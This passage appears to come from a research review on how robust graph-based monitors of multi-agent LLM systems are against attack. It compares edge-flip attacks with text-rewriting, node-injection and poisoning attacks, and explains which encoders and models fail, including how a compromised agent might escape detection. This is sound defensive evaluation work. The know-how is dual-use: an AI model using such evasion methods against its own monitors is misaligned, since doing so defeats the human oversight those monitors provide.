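Most research on attacking GNNs concerns adding or removing edges, but in a group of agents the software often controls which agents may message which others. *INFA-Guard* (2026) records these permissions in an adjacency matrix. An attacker who controls one agent's prompt influences what that agent writes but may not be able to change the matrix. Fraudsters and malware authors face similar limits on which parts of a graph they can change.

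Edge flips would also be easy to check in such small graphs. Eight agents have 56 possible directed edges, so there are only 29,316 ways to flip one to three of them. A developer could test all of these, but could not test everything an agent might write.

A guarantee against edge changes doesn't protect against feature changes. The toy classifier's label withstands any two edge flips, but changing a neighbour's feature from 1 to −1 lowers the sum by 2, so two such changes take it from 2 to −2 and change the label to B. Certificates for feature changes exist, but they cover only changes up to a set number of features or a set size. Neither limit fits text well, because one changed word can alter a message's meaning while rewording the whole message can leave it intact.

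Here too, an attacker's changes may alter the true label. If a rewritten message no longer does any harm, a monitor is correct to let it through. A test should therefore count a missed detection only if the attack on the agents still works.

Text and structure are harder to separate in GRAD because its rules draw edges partly from the wording of operations. The exact edges may not matter much. Removing all edges between operations lowered GRAD's AUROC on Decomp from 97.0% to 89.8%, but rewiring them at random, with the same edge types and the same number of edges per node, gave 95.9%. The difference between the random and original wiring was too small to rule out chance. This doesn't establish that GRAD is robust to worst-case edge changes, because the rewiring was random.

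### Text attacks and edge attacks compared

The closest evidence on text attacks comes from graphs of papers, web pages, products and social media users. In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ten such graphs to compare ordinary GNNs, GNNs with defences, and classifiers based on language models. One of the language-model classifiers, SFT-neighbor, reads a node's text together with the text of up to six neighbours.

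In the main evasion tests, the attacker either changed 20% of the edges or used a language model to replace the text of 40% of the test nodes. Models that resisted one attack tended to be weak against the other. SFT-neighbor and the GNN defence GNNGuard were among the best against edge changes but lost much more accuracy when the text changed, while the plain GCN showed the opposite pattern.

Language-model classifiers were also more vulnerable than GNNs to poisoned text. When the attacker replaced the text of 80% of the training nodes, SFT-neighbor's accuracy on CiteSeer dropped by 25%, while most GNNs lost 5% to 10%.

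The robustness of GNNs depended heavily on the text encoder. Lei and colleagues ran a subtler attack that changes individual words while trying to preserve the meaning, and designed it against a GCN that used the MiniLM encoder. The table gives accuracy on Cora when the defender used MiniLM, simple word counts, or another encoder, RoBERTa.

| Model | MiniLM | Word counts | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
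| GCN | 57.3% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| RobustGCN | 76.3% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| GNNGuard | 49.6% | 80.4% | 71.4% |

Testing an agent monitor with a different encoder from its own could therefore make it look much more robust than it is. GNNGuard's good results against edge changes may also overstate its robustness, because Lei and colleagues designed those attacks on a GCN that used word counts and then transferred them to models that used RoBERTa.

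Lei and colleagues also tested an attack that adds new nodes with misleading text, which resembles adding a malicious agent to a group. This attack was also designed for word counts. On Cora, with 60 new nodes, a GCN was 59.3% accurate with word counts and 85.4% with RoBERTa, and SFT-neighbor was 79.9% accurate. They conclude that such attacks are especially harmful to models that rely on text, but this wasn't true on PubMed, where SFT-neighbor was the most accurate model under this attack, at 94.7%.

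The GCN's resistance to replaced text may not extend to agents. In a citation graph, a paper's neighbours are mostly similar to it, so averaging over them helps correct for replaced text. A newly compromised agent has uncompromised neighbours, so the same averaging could make it harder to detect. G-Safeguard's GNN trains on labelled attacks and can learn to give more weight to an agent's own text, but Wang and colleagues didn't test how much it does so.

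Lei and colleagues' own defence, SFT-auto, trains a language model to detect text that doesn't fit a node's surroundings, and then classifies such nodes from their neighbours alone. It performed more evenly across the two kinds of attack than the other models did. When they replaced the language model with a GCN, detection of the altered texts was 6 to 17 times worse. A GNN given only encoded text may therefore miss changes that a language model would detect, although running a language model on every message takes more time and computation.
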